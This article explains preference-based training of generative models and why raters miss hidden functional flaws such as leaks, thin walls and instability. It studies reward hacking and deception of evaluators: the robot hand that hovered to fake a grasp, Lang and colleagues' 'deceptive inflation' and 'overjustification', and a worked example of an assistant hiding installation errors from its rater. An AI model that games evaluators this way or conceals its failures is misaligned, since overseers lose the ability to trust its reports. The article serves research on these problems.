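# Preference feedback and the hidden functional requirements of generated artifacts

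## Preference feedback and functional requirements

Preference feedback is a method of improving a generative AI model by having people compare its outputs. A rater looks at two answers or two pictures and picks the better one, and training then pushes the model toward outputs that raters would pick. The method became widely known through chatbots and has since spread to models that produce artifacts, meaning things made to be used, such as 3D models, machine parts and programs. An artifact has to please the person who asked for it and also has to work. A rater's choice is good evidence that the artifact pleases, but whether it is also evidence that the artifact works depends on what the rater could see and what the rater knew.

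*InstructMesh* (Faruqi, Hradilak and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated coffee mug with a dragon-shaped handle. It looked like a mug, but nothing could be poured into it because its lid was sealed. A picture taken from the side, at table height, would show the dragon and the curve of the wall. It would not show whether the mug meets most of its functional requirements, such as holding water, having walls thick enough for a 3D printer to build, and staying upright when let go.

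Faruqi and colleagues trace such flaws to training. Developers typically train 3D generators against images, which rewards a shape for how it looks, so a closed opening or a thin wall may go unnoticed until someone prints the object and tries to use it. The method in *Functionalizing AI-Generated 3D Shapes via Interior Geometry Construction* (2026) builds usable interiors into generated shapes without changing their exteriors. One printed result is a watering can whose hollow body connects to its spout. A rater who saw only the outside of the can before and after the change would have seen almost no difference, even though only the modified version pours.

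A model can be watertight in the geometric sense and still fail as a container. Generators usually deliver a shape as a mesh, a surface made of flat polygons, and a mesh is watertight when that surface closes completely and encloses a definite volume. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for machine-generated computer-aided design (CAD) models, which define each part with exact, editable geometry. It applies the same idea to solids, which must have no open boundaries. According to *WildFab* (2026), software that prepares models for printing generally assumes a watertight solid, so people repair imperfect models first. A forced repair can thicken thin shells or fill a space that the designer meant to leave empty. The mug with the sealed lid could pass the watertight test even though nobody could pour coffee into it.

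### How preference feedback works

Preference feedback is built from pairwise choices, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that raters are asked only to choose because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer an output, though developers often reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. Midjourney, an image generator, collects its comparisons from customers, who see several pictures for each request and select the one they want.

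Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a preference comparison is often only better than the alternative, not correct, and that sometimes every answer offered is wrong. For example, a rater comparing two mugs that are both sealed shut still chooses one, even though neither can be filled.

To turn wins into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, notes, statisticians first developed for matches between players in games. It gives each output a score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

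P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If A and B have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. If A's score is one point higher, A is chosen about 73% of the time; a two-point lead raises this to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred to every score changes none of them. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no point above which a mug is good enough. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the formula is a local approximation to a complicated process, not a claim that human values are literally a single number.

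Comparisons also fail to record how much better one option is than the other. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose a rater always values option A at 1, but values option B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they recognize its value and at 0 in the rest, where they overlook it. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, although the rater's values for B average 4 even with the oversights included. A sound joint hidden inside a mug handle is much like option B.

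Raters cannot look at everything a generator produces during training, so developers train a network, called a reward model, to supply the scores. They usually start from an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number. For each recorded pair, training adjusts the network so that the winner scores above the loser. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. This penalty is about 0.31 when the winner leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point. Sun argues that the exact scores hardly matter for later use, as long as the reward model puts outputs in the right order. It learns that order from labels, which can come from ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic verifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that such choices determine which distinctions the reward model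 can learn. If no rater saw the inside of a mug, the labels carry information about the inside only by chance, for instance if thick-walled mugs also look sturdier.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involves collecting the choices, fitting the reward model, and then optimizing the generator against it. In the last stage, the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the goal as the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the generator has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on outputs that resemble the ones raters compared. A smaller β lets the generator drift further to reach a higher score.

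Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. With the drift penalty in place, any reward has a best possible generator, and Rafailov and colleagues work backwards from that generator to the reward. An output's reward equals β times the logarithm of a ratio (the new generator's probability of producing the output, divided by the starting generator's) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference. Developers can therefore train the generator directly on pairs, raising the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with the largest corrections where the generator has the order most wrong. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of image generators, uses a version that compares the model's training losses on the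 two images, and describes DPO as more efficient to train than RLHF. DPO still learns from the raters' pairs, so it misses any property that played no part in their choices, just as a reward model does.

Pictures can be used both to guide the generation of 3D objects and to evaluate the results. *Preference Score Distillation* (2026) steers a text-to-3D generator with rewards that come from preferences about two-dimensional images. Raters then compared the resulting objects on appearance, structure, agreement with the text and overall performance, all of which, including structure, they judged by looking.

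### Requirements and wishes

Lambert contrasts asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. Only the second question has a right answer. Judging a mug involves both kinds of question, and design engineers have long kept them apart. *Checklist for Generating Requirements* (Daalhuizen, 2018), a text from the Delft Design Guide, defines a requirement as an objective that any design alternative must meet. An alternative that misses even one requirement "cannot be chosen". The list also includes wishes, for which more is better but falling short does not rule an alternative out.

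NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* reserves "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals, and bans words that make a requirement impossible to verify, such as "sufficient", "robust", "light-weight" and "maximize". For the mug, one might write that it shall hold 300 millilitres of water for an hour without leaking, that no wall shall be thinner than 2 millimetres, and that it shall stay upright, full or empty, on a surface tilted by 5 degrees. (These numbers are illustrative; the real ones would depend on the printer, the material and the user.) The mug should also be light and the dragon handsome, but these are goals.

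NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition* also distinguishes what a system must do from how well it must do it. For a controller that steers a rocket engine, "Provide vehicle control about the pitch and yaw axes" is a function. Engineers then have to specify how well the controller must perform it, for example by swivelling the engine up to 9 degrees (±0.1) and supplying a force of 40,000 pounds (±500). For generated artifacts, it is simplest to use *functional requirement* to mean both together, a condition the artifact must meet to do its job, with a threshold that it passes or fails. Verification is the engineering term for showing that a design meets each of its requirements.

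The distinction matters to preference feedback because only wishes can be traded against each other. A better dragon can make up for a slightly heavy mug, but not for a leak. A reward model, though, outputs a single number, and Lambert describes preference modeling as, at best, compressing many dimensions into one. A fine handle can therefore outweigh a hole in the base. Engineers avoid this with a gate, a rule that rejects any artifact that fails a check, however much raters like it. Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues make the same distinction in *Beyond Statistical Similarity*, a guide to evaluating generative models in engineering, where constraint satisfaction is scored 0 or 1 and performance is something to maximize.

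Real thresholds are less sharp than the test above implies. It rejects a wall of 1.99 millimetres and accepts one of 2.00, though no drinker could tell them apart. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore also list a measure of how far a design lies on either side of the boundary, and NASA tells engineers to ask what the worst outcome would be if they doubled or tripled a tolerance. A check also can't catch a sealed lid unless someone has thought to list "the top shall be open" as a requirement. Daalhuizen reports that lists of 40 or 50 requirements are not uncommon, and that a specification is never really complete, because new requirements keep turning up during the work.

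### What raters can see and what they can judge

Preference feedback can improve an artifact's function as well as its looks when raters can see and understand the functional requirement. For example, raters prefer an intact mug to one whose handle is missing or detached, provided the picture shows the defect.

Other properties are hidden, meaning that the display does not reveal them to the rater. No outside view of an opaque mug shows the thickness of its wall, and a side view does not show the sealed lid. If an output's quality depends on something missing from the display, no function of the display can express that quality, and a reward model trained on the raters' labels has the same limitation. Casper and colleagues call the general problem partial observability and class it as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within the RLHF framework. Often the remedy is a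 better display, such as a view from above that shows the lid or a cutaway that shows the wall's thickness.

Other properties are visible, but judging them takes expertise or calculation. Regenwetter and colleagues show two bicycle frames that look almost the same; by most measures of distance, they would be the most similar pair among thousands of designs. Under the same load, one deflects by 0.05 centimetres and the other by 10.46, because the second frame's geometry does not quite connect. The break is visible in the drawing, but a rater could look straight at it without guessing how it affects the stiffness.

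Whether the dragon mug stands is partly a question of this kind. An object tips over when the vertical line through its center of mass falls outside its base, and a heavy dragon shifts the center of mass toward the handle. The rater can see the dragon and the base but has to estimate the weight of each part by eye. *Shaping Realities* (Faruqi, Tian and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about a vase, whose base a stylist may reshape freely as long as the vase remains stable. Strength is even harder to judge. The standard tool is finite-element analysis, which divides a part into many small elements and calculates stress and deformation across them. It requires software skill, structural knowledge and computing power that most people printing a mug at home do not have.

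Casper and colleagues treat this difficulty as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. A calculation may solve the problem if someone can set one up and its assumptions hold, but providing more pictures will not.

Which kind a requirement belongs to can depend on the rater and the display. Casper and colleagues note that a rater short of time or attention is in effect missing information. An engineer may also spot at a glance a weak joint that a novice would never notice. Some requirements belong to two kinds at once. If the dragon is hollow, the mug's balance depends on a cavity that can't be seen from outside, and judging it takes a calculation that few raters would do in their heads. The distinction is still useful for sorting the nine cases that follow, which range from a simulated robot hand to car wheels.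 In some cases the display hid the decisive property, while in others the raters could see the whole shape but lacked the calculation. The robot hand is the clearest case of a poor display, since its raters judged a three-dimensional task from flat images.

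## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind reported that people could teach a simulated robot by comparing short videos of its movements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. It also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object in the video.

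*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full. The robot's control program, or policy, starts by moving at random. Raters see two clips of one or two seconds each and pick the one in which better things happen, declare a tie, or click "can't tell". The reward model and the policy then train at the same time, while raters keep comparing new clips. The raters were contractors, who averaged three to five seconds per comparison and were instructed to judge only events they had seen in the clip.

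In an image from a single camera, everything along one line of sight lands on the same spot, so a hand in front of a ball can cover the same part of the picture as a hand closed around it. Nearer objects look larger, but that clue is weak, because a hand at nine tenths of the ball's distance looks only 11% larger than a hand touching the ball. A rater would have to know how large the hand should look and notice the difference within a second or two.

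The method can produce policies that "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI put it, without any intention to mislead. Some of the robot's early movements probably put the hand in front of the ball by chance. If raters mistook these for grasps and voted for them, the reward model would have learned to score them highly, and training would have made them more common. Holding a hand in front of a ball is presumably also easier to learn than closing simulated fingers around it.

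To fix the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the raters to judge. The robot's learning method stayed the same. The announcement doesn't report how often raters were wrong before or after the change, so the case shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

Because a simulator tracks every object's position, a few lines of code could also have tested whether the ball moved with the hand. Requiring clips to pass this test would have ruled out those in which the hand only hovered, however convincing they looked. But the research aimed to teach tasks from human judgments without writing such rules.

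### Why more votes do not help

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the hovering hand as an example of a system that meets the letter of an objective but not its purpose. They note that developers can collect more feedback to correct a policy that exploits errors in the reward model. This works when the reward model has generalized badly from sound votes, but not when the votes themselves rest on a misleading picture.

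Suppose two mugs look identical on screen, but one leaks. Raters can't tell which, so if the mugs appear in random order, each should win half the time. The intact mug's share of the votes will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 50% after 100 votes, and within half a point after 10,000. The extra votes only measure the tie more precisely, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a tie means equal scores. Christiano and colleagues counted a declared tie as half a vote for each clip, which also pulls the scores together. They excluded "can't tell" answers from the data.

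Better raters don't help either if they see the same picture and know nothing else about the mugs. Even an engineer who understands leaks perfectly would choose each mug equally often.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error. Their model assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so it never predicts more than 95% agreement, however large the difference between two clips. Such random errors average out as votes accumulate, but the error about the robot hand was systematic, because the same picture could mislead every rater in the same direction.

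Giving the reward model more information than the raters had doesn't help either. In the simulated robot tasks, the reward model received the simulator's readings and the robot's actions instead of the video the raters watched. Readings that included the positions of the hand and the ball would be enough to distinguish a grasp from a hover. But training fits the reward model to the raters' votes, which were the same for both. A reward model that read a mug's entire mesh would have the same problem, because the mesh includes the thickness of every wall but the votes don't depend on it.

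Some properties are invisible in video. The standard versions of these robot tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties because a person watching a clip can't see torque. That was reasonable for comparing learning methods. However, a real robot's motors and gears have torque limits, and nothing in the votes would keep a policy within them.

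Raters cannot always solve this problem by voting more cautiously, for example by distrusting any picture that could be a fake. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example in which no voting rule works. Applied to the hand, the example involves three behaviors. The robot can try to grasp the ball, which usually works but sometimes visibly fails. It can hover, which always looks like a grasp, or miss on purpose, which always looks like a miss. If raters score apparent grasps above misses, hovering comes out best because it never produces a visible miss. If they score apparent grasps below misses, missing on purpose comes out best. The genuine attempt, the only behavior that does the job, never comes out ahead because it sometimes looks like a grasp and sometimes like a miss.

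### Attractive mugs that leak

Raters' votes between identical-looking mugs leave function to chance. Preference training can do worse than chance when better-looking mugs are less likely to work. For example, a generator might make 50 attractive mugs, 20 of which hold water, and 50 plain mugs, 40 of which do, so 60% of its mugs work. Raters can't see leaks, so they vote for the attractive mugs, and training continues until the generator makes nothing else. If attractive mugs still work as often as before, only 40% of the new output holds water.

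When an attractive mug is paired at random with a plain one, both work or both leak in 44% of pairs, so choosing the prettier one does no harm. In 48% of pairs, the plain mug works and the attractive one leaks, and in the remaining 8% the reverse is true. So when only one mug works, a rater who goes by looks picks the leaking one six times out of seven, without misjudging anything shown on the screen.

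The result depends on how many mugs of each kind hold water. If 40 of the attractive mugs and 20 of the plain ones had held water, the same training would have raised the working share from 60% to 80%. If 30 of each had held water, the share would have stayed at 60%. Appearance can be a useful guide to function, and a developer can check whether it is by testing a sample of each kind. Testing every mug before the vote and discarding those that leak would leave 20 attractive and 40 plain mugs, and raters could then choose on looks without picking one that leaks.

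*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a general reason to expect looks and function to diverge under training. It applies a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. An AI system divides limited effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts no more effort into the uncovered qualities than the ideal division would, and usually less.

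For example, suppose a mug's looks and its watertightness matter equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is then 50–50. Now suppose that ratings, which cover only looks, drive half of the system's behavior, and the true goal drives the other half. Looks then carry twice the weight of watertightness. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the split becomes 80–20. Looks improve by about 26%, and watertightness falls by 37%.

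Wang and Huang call this outcome an equilibrium, meaning that it follows from the incentives and would return in some form after each repair. If developers add a leak test, the evaluation covers watertightness but still misses some other quality, perhaps resistance to boiling water. The proof assumes that each unit of effort improves only one quality, but a thick wall can make a mug both look sturdy and be stronger, so training on looks can help. A generator with more total effort available could also make mugs that leak less than before, though still more than they need to.

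### What RLHF maximizes when raters see only part

Lang and colleagues develop a general theory of the robot hand's problem. A state is a complete description of a situation at one moment, such as the position of the ball and every joint in the hand. A run of the robot is a sequence of states, and each sequence has a true value to the rater, called its return and written G. The true quality of a policy, J, is the average return of the sequences it produces.

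Raters see observations instead of states. An observation kernel gives the probability of each observation in each state. With a fixed camera and no noise, each state produces exactly one image, so the kernel is deterministic. Different states can still produce the same image, as happened with the grasping hand and the hovering hand.

The rater uses the images to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence that could have produced them. The rater values the clip at its average return under that belief. Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and a hover 0, and the rater is 90% sure that a clip shows a grasp. The clip is worth 0.9 to the rater, whatever really happened. Lang and colleagues write G_obs for this apparent return and J_obs for a policy's average apparent return. Votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones.

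Ordinary RLHF treats the votes as if raters had seen everything, which Lang and colleagues call the naive application. With deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, the scores it learns are the apparent returns, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues therefore conclude in Proposition 4.1 that RLHF's optimal policy is the one with the highest J_obs, meaning the one whose behavior looks best to the raters. They show that the same holds for DPO.

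Suppose a real attempt to grasp succeeds 70% of the time and visibly misses otherwise, while hovering always looks like a grasp. Suppose also that raters believe every apparent grasp is real. The policy that tries to grasp then has a true and apparent quality of 0.7. The hovering policy has a true quality of 0 but an apparent quality of 1, so RLHF selects it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

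Lang and colleagues use two measures of how far a sequence's apparent return differs from its true return. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return is higher, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it is lower. Each error is zero when the difference goes the other way.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if its average overestimation error and its apparent quality, J_obs, are both higher. Hovering meets this definition relative to grasping, since its overestimation error is 1 instead of 0 and its J_obs is 1 instead of 0.7. The definition refers only to averages, so a policy can meet it without any intent to deceive.

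A policy shows *overjustification* if both its average underestimation error and its true quality are lower than the other policy's. It gives the rater a more accurate impression but sacrifices too much quality to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going over the previous week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A mug generator might similarly put a window in the wall, which would let raters see the wall's thickness but weaken the mug.

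The same task can produce either failure, depending on how suspicious the rater is. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. Stopping after the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it down to −4. The assistant can also switch off the installation's error messages. A failure then leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, but is worth −5 because the rater dislikes hidden errors.

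In the table, the "trusting" rater thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log conceals a failure, and CUDA installations succeed half the time. The "suspicious" rater puts the chance at 90%, and installations succeed 10% of the time.

| What the assistant does | Trusting rater: true value | Trusting rater: apparent value | Suspicious rater: true value | Suspicious rater: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
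| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, the best policy is to install CUDA and show any errors, but hiding the errors looks better, so RLHF selects deceptive inflation, in which the assistant hides them. With the suspicious rater, the best policy is to stop after the driver, since the CUDA installation will probably fail. But stopping looks terrible to this rater, who assumes that the assistant has concealed a failure. RLHF therefore selects overjustification, in which the assistant attempts the installation anyway and displays the errors to prove that it is hiding nothing.

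Suspicion alone is a weak deterrent here. When the installation is worth attempting, hiding errors benefits the assistant until the rater is more than 83% sure that an unexplained log conceals a failure. That threshold would fall to 20% if a hidden failure lost the assistant 20 points more than an open one, instead of 1 point more.

### What the theorem proves

The main result, Theorem 4.5, shows that under the theory's assumptions, RLHF can fail only through deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Suppose that observations are deterministic, that the policy that looks best to raters isn't truly the best, and that a truly best policy doesn't look best. Then the policy that RLHF selects must show at least one of these failures compared with that truly best policy.

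The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J, the gap between apparent and true quality. The selected policy has higher apparent quality than the truly best one but lower true quality, so its gap is larger. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both. In the trusting rater's case, the gap grows from 0 to 1.5 when the assistant hides its errors, entirely because overestimation increases.

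The theorem doesn't establish how often RLHF selects the wrong policy or how much is lost when it does. Those questions require experiments, and some experiments have found that RLHF leads people to approve wrong work more often. A policy can also look better than it is and still be the best one available. Lang and colleagues construct cases where this happens, and others where a poor policy looks worse than it is. A developer who finds that raters overrate a generator's mugs therefore still has to compare the mugs with the alternatives to tell whether choosing that generator was a mistake.

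The theory also idealizes the raters by assuming that they average over their beliefs and vote by a fixed formula. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. Another assumption is that raters don't know which policy produced the clips. If they knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true quality would be equal. For instance, raters who knew that the hand always hovered would give every clip a zero, however convincing it looked. Nobody has that knowledge in practice, but developers could bring raters closer to it by testing a sample of outputs and reporting the failure rate. Raters who learned that 60% of attractive mugs leak might stop favoring them, even though they still couldn't tell which ones leaked.

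### Correcting for what raters believed

Lang and colleagues also consider a developer who knows the raters' beliefs. The developer looks for values that would explain the votes, given what the raters thought they were seeing, and then trains the policy on those values. This requires a learning system with access to the full states, which a simulator or a mesh file can provide.

The votes may still fit more than one answer. Suppose raters who see an apparent grasp are 90% sure it is a grasp and 10% sure it is a hover. Let g be the value of a real grasp and h the value of a hover, both measured against a clip of an idle hand. The votes determine only the combination 0.9g + 0.1h. If that equals 0.9, the votes fit both the correct answer, g = 1 and h = 0, and the answer g = 0 and h = 9, which would train the robot to hover. More votes on the same kind of clip can't distinguish between the two.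 But suppose raters who see a second camera angle are only 10% sure of a grasp and 90% sure of a hover, and clips from that angle turn out to be worth 0.1. Then only g = 1 and h = 0 satisfies both equations.

Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for what the votes leave undetermined, and they prove in Theorem 5.2 that it equals ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The set ker **B** contains every change to the returns that leaves the raters' believed averages unchanged, and im **Γ** contains every set of returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. A nonzero change in both sets would alter the goal without altering any vote. If there is no such change, the votes determine the true returns up to a constant.

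Lang and colleagues tested the correction on the CUDA task and a similar one, using a simulated rater whose beliefs the learning system knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors because some ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that result to luck.

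When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns (Theorem 5.4). Finding out what raters believe is harder, because beliefs differ from person to person and no real rater assigns probabilities to entire sequences of states. Where ambiguity remains, the correction can make the result worse, since some of the values that fit the votes lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF would. Lang and colleagues advise caution about using RLHF when raters see only part of what happens.

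### Later work on the theory

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models raters' beliefs more realistically. Raters think in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, and a belief is a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. The developer treats each vote as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If raters approve of a clip of the hand hovering because they think it has the ball, their approval counts in favor of holding the ball rather than hovering.

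In one of their examples, a rater scores several pieces of code but overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. If the rater never notices a vulnerability, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a learning system could even treat them as desirable. Adding one piece of code in which the rater does notice a vulnerability solves the problem, even if the rater still overlooks the first one. The value of a vulnerability is then the score of code that seems valid but vulnerable minus the score of code that seems valid and not vulnerable.

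The general condition, which Lang and Forré call completeness, is that scaling and adding the feature combinations raters believe they have seen must be able to produce every combination that can really occur. A single cutaway picture of a leaking mug might be enough to establish how much raters mind leaks, but the developer would still need the geometry or a test to find out which of the other mugs leak. A developer can therefore learn from modeling beliefs how much a requirement matters to people, but not whether a particular artifact meets it.

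Lang and Forré also prove that the developer's model of the raters need not be exact. A broader model is enough if it can represent the same values and feedback as the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, perhaps prompting it to consider the input as a typical human evaluator would, so that it reproduces the raters' oversights. They call this step the most speculative part of the proposal and haven't tested it.

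Raters could still misjudge some artifacts even if they were shown everything. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observability from misprediction, in which people fail to foresee the consequences of interacting with an AI system. A buyer could examine every surface of a mug and still not foresee that the handle will come off after a month of use.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the gap between apparent and true quality. They prove that penalties based on the full record of a system's actions can cancel the advantage it gains by looking better than it is, if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's errors are small enough.

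## A crowd asked to judge the strength of brackets from pictures

Raters misjudged the robot hand because a flat image left out depth. People can also misjudge an artifact when they see its whole shape but can't work out how it will behave. In *When Crowdsourcing Fails* (2015), Burnap, Ren and colleagues asked 181 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the strength of eight brackets from pictures. Each bracket had to hold up a weight at its free end.

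All eight brackets contained the same amount of material, so raters could not simply choose the heaviest. They looked at the full set for at least 20 seconds and then scored the brackets one at a time, in random order, from 1 ("Very Weak") to 5 ("Very Strong"). Some people gave only ratings above 3, so the researchers stretched each person's ratings to run from 1 to 5.

Burnap and colleagues computed the true scores by calculating how far each bracket deformed under the same load and converting the results to the same scale. This measures stiffness rather than strength, and a stiff part can still crack. A rater who considered which bracket would break first might therefore have given a sensible answer to a slightly different question.

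The researchers measured accuracy by mean squared error, the squared difference between the crowd's score and the true score, averaged over all eight brackets. Simply averaging everyone's ratings gave an error of 1.001, which corresponds to a typical miss of one point. If the true scores had been evenly spaced from 1 to 5, neighboring brackets would have been only 0.57 points apart, and giving every bracket a 3 would have produced an error of 1.71. The crowd therefore probably knew something about the brackets, but not enough to tell similar ones apart.

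This measure may slightly understate the crowd's ability. When people disagree, their average score moves toward the middle of the scale even if the brackets stay in the right order, and preference training depends mostly on the order. Burnap and colleagues report errors in the scores but not how often the crowd ranked a weaker bracket above a stronger one.

### Why the expert-finding model failed

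Burnap and colleagues asked a crowd to judge how far brackets bend because software can calculate the correct answer. They were more interested in properties that are difficult or impossible to simulate, such as how easy a vehicle is to maintain. If only a few people in a crowd can judge such a property, the average mostly reflects everyone else's answers, so the researchers built a statistical model to find the experts and give them more weight.

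The model treats each rating as the true score plus a random error, which tends to be smaller for raters with more expertise. It infers both the true scores and each rater's expertise from the ratings alone. If non-experts guess at random, their answers scatter while experts' answers land close together, so agreement is a sign of expertise. In the standard formula for combining noisy measurements, a measurement's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error. A rater usually off by half a point would then count 16 times as much as one usually off by two points.

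Burnap, Ren and colleagues (2013) found in *A simulation based estimation of crowd ability and its influence* that, with simulated crowds, the approach came much closer to the true scores than averaging did, even when only a small percentage of the raters were capable. But with the 181 real people, the model's error was 1.728, far worse than averaging. Rating every bracket a 3 would have produced about the same error if the true scores were evenly spaced.

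To find out why, Burnap and colleagues searched for clusters of people who had roughly agreed on the scores of all eight brackets. Of the five clusters they found, one came fairly close to the true scores, and they called its members experts. The other four were consistently wrong.

| Whose ratings | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, averaged | 1.001 | 1.00 |
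| Everyone, weighted by the expert-finding model | 1.728 | 1.31 |
| The expert cluster | 0.544 | 0.74 |
| The four wrong clusters | 1.415, 1.652, 2.203 and 6.031 | 1.19 to 2.46 |
| People in no cluster | 1.339 | 1.16 |
| Everyone except the experts | 1.060 | 1.03 |
| Everyone except the four wrong clusters | 1.228 | 1.11 |

The model could not distinguish people who agreed because they were right from people who shared a mistake. Its assumption of random error resembles the one Christiano and colleagues made about their raters, and it failed for a similar reason. Burnap and colleagues don't explain what people in the wrong clusters were thinking, but people who share a rule of thumb, such as "thick bars make a strong bracket", will share its errors. The members of the worst cluster may have ranked the brackets in nearly reverse order. With evenly spaced true scores, an exactly reversed ranking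 would have an error of 6.86. Some of them may have read the scale backwards.

Two further simulations show how much the model depends on the size of the clusters. When the researchers added ten artificial raters with perfect answers to the 181 real ones, the model did find the experts. They also simulated a crowd of two groups, one always right and the other consistently wrong about a single design. As the proportions of the two groups changed, the error from averaging changed gradually, but the model's error jumped between two levels because it treated one group or the other as the experts, depending on the group's size and how closely its members agreed.

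The researchers could identify the real experts only because they already had the calculated answers. They also picked the best of five clusters after seeing the errors, so some of that cluster's accuracy may be luck. The exact errors depend on the analysis. The 2014 manuscript of the paper, *A Study of Crowd Ability and its Influence on Crowdsourced Evaluation*, reports an error of 0.796 for the expert cluster and errors from 1.805 to 6.275 for the others. In both versions, one cluster has a clearly lower error than the other four.

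Carmakers that invited the public to help design vehicles had already turned to their own staff to sort good judgments from bad. According to Burnap and colleagues, Fiat received so many inexpert submissions for its Mio concept car that it had its design and engineering teams filter them. Local Motors let a crowd evaluate designs for its Rally Fighter but gave heavy weight to its own design team.

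### Why removing the wrong raters made things worse

Discarding the four wrong clusters raised the average's error from 1.001 to 1.228, because their mistakes had been canceling out other people's.

Suppose a bracket's true score is 3, the people in no cluster give it an average of 4.2, and a wrong cluster half as large gives it an average of 2. The combined average is about 3.5, which is closer to the truth than either group's average. In the actual data, adding the four wrong clusters to the people in no cluster lowered the error from 1.339 to 1.060, while adding the expert cluster instead lowered it only to 1.228. The wrong clusters had more members, so they moved the average further.

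This kind of cancellation requires different groups to be wrong, by chance, in opposite directions about the same bracket, and a developer without the true scores couldn't tell whether that had happened.

### Better raters can help when the shape is visible

A picture of a bracket, together with the load, gives enough information to calculate the bracket's strength, whereas the pictures of the leaking mugs didn't show what was needed to judge them. The raters were also asked directly about function, not about which bracket they liked. But most of them had no way to work out the strength from the shape.

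In *Wisdom of Micro-Crowds in Evaluating Solutions to Esoteric Engineering Problems*, Ulu, Messersmith and colleagues had 15 mechanical engineering graduate students, not necessarily specialists in structures, rate the same eight brackets. On the 1-to-5 scale, their averaged ratings were typically off by 0.79 points, compared with 1.36 for the online crowd. (The crowd's figure is higher than in the table above, possibly because the two teams rescaled the ratings differently.) The students did about as well as the expert cluster, and the researchers had chosen them by their training, before seeing any ratings.

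An expert-finding model reduced the students' typical error to 0.69 points but increased the online crowd's to 1.57. Ulu and colleagues suggest that such models need raters with a minimum level of knowledge, because their agreement is then more likely to mean they are right. The students' combined answer was more accurate than 93% of the individual students' answers, so a small panel of engineers may be better than a single engineer.

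The students also did better on questions about 3D printing. One question asked how much support material an object would need in each of six orientations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average was typically off by 0.11 and the online crowd's by 0.40. The advantage of training was less clear for rough concepts, such as devices for shelling peanuts without electricity. The students' average for these concepts differed from the ratings of two trained experts by 0.24, and applying the expert-finding model increased the gap to 0.33. These concepts have no calculated true scores, so the experts' ratings may have been wrong rather than the students'.

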